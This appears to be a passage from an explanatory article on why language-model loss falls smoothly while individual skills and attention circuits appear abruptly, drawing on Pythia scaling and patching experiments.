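If each skill also takes the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to the number of parameters $N$. The remaining loss is then proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, a smooth power law like the ones researchers observe.

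Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 across the first six of seven Pythia model sizes. If the theory were exactly right, the thousandth skill would help with about one token in 22,000, so learning it would have no visible effect on the average loss. A model would need roughly 4,200 times as many skills to halve its remaining loss. Such small effects would explain why most new mechanisms, unlike induction heads, leave no bump in the loss curve.

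The theory also covers training data. If a model needs $\tau$ examples of a skill to learn it, then $D$ training examples are enough to learn every skill with $Dp_k \ge \tau$. The number of learned skills grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the remaining loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the limits set by data and model size. On this account, a larger model gains few rare skills if its training text has too few examples of them.

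To show that this can happen, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles at once. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law, so some were much more common than others. Networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, roughly from most to least common, but their total loss fell smoothly.

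Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on about 10 million tokens of real text as Pythia models grew. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest this is because most predictions depend on more than one skill. This may be right, but it makes the theory of sudden jumps harder to test, because enough small jumps added together look the same as gradual improvement.

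A power law also doesn't prove that skills arrive in discrete units. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper also proposes other models of skill learning that produce power laws. The strongest support for discrete skills comes from watching individual skills appear, as Baherwani and colleagues did. The theory assumes that skills are discrete, but if it is right, mechanisms have many real discontinuities, and a smooth loss curve is not evidence against them.

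### What can form before the score moves

Even when a skill appears abruptly, most of its circuit may already exist. Baherwani and colleagues compared the first snapshot in which a Pythia model could do a task with the snapshot just before it. They put the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later snapshot into the earlier one and left everything else unchanged, including what the heads copy and how later layers use it.

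This recovered most of the gain in the probability of the right token. The earlier model could therefore already do much of the remaining computation, even though its score was close to zero. The researchers chose the 16 heads that helped most on the same prompt, so the experiment shows that attention patterns can be enough, but not that the model needs all 16. The result fits the finding that the sub-circuits of an induction head are of little use until all are in place.

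The attention patterns seem to change more suddenly. In an artificial task, each output depended on three bits out of 16, and the model had to learn which ones to attend to. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell in steps. At one step, two heads changed from attending almost evenly to attending to the right bits. When the researchers pushed attention towards the right bits from the start, the model learned the task almost immediately, so it had spent most of the long plateau finding the attention pattern.

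Longer inputs made this search harder. In a second task, a model had to attend to a few neighbouring cells in the previous row of a grid. Longer rows meant a longer plateau, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. With help directing their attention, they needed only about 100 steps at any length. A researcher who stopped training at 10,000 steps might have thought the model was too small, although it had enough capacity.

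More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. This could partly explain why larger models acquire such skills earlier. Parameter count would then affect how quickly models learn, but they wouldn't need to reach a certain size to develop the mechanism. The experiments with real text cover only models below 1 billion parameters and fairly simple skills, so we can't conclude from them that planning or hidden reasoning develops in the same way.

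A score can also stay flat after the model has learned a task, while the mechanism behind it changes. In Li and Webb's large model, accuracy was already near its maximum when the symbolic mechanism formed. In grokking, by contrast, the circuit grows before accuracy on new examples rises. In both cases, the score doesn't show when the mechanism formed. To find out, researchers need to repeat a causal test, such as patching, on snapshots from before, during and after the jump.
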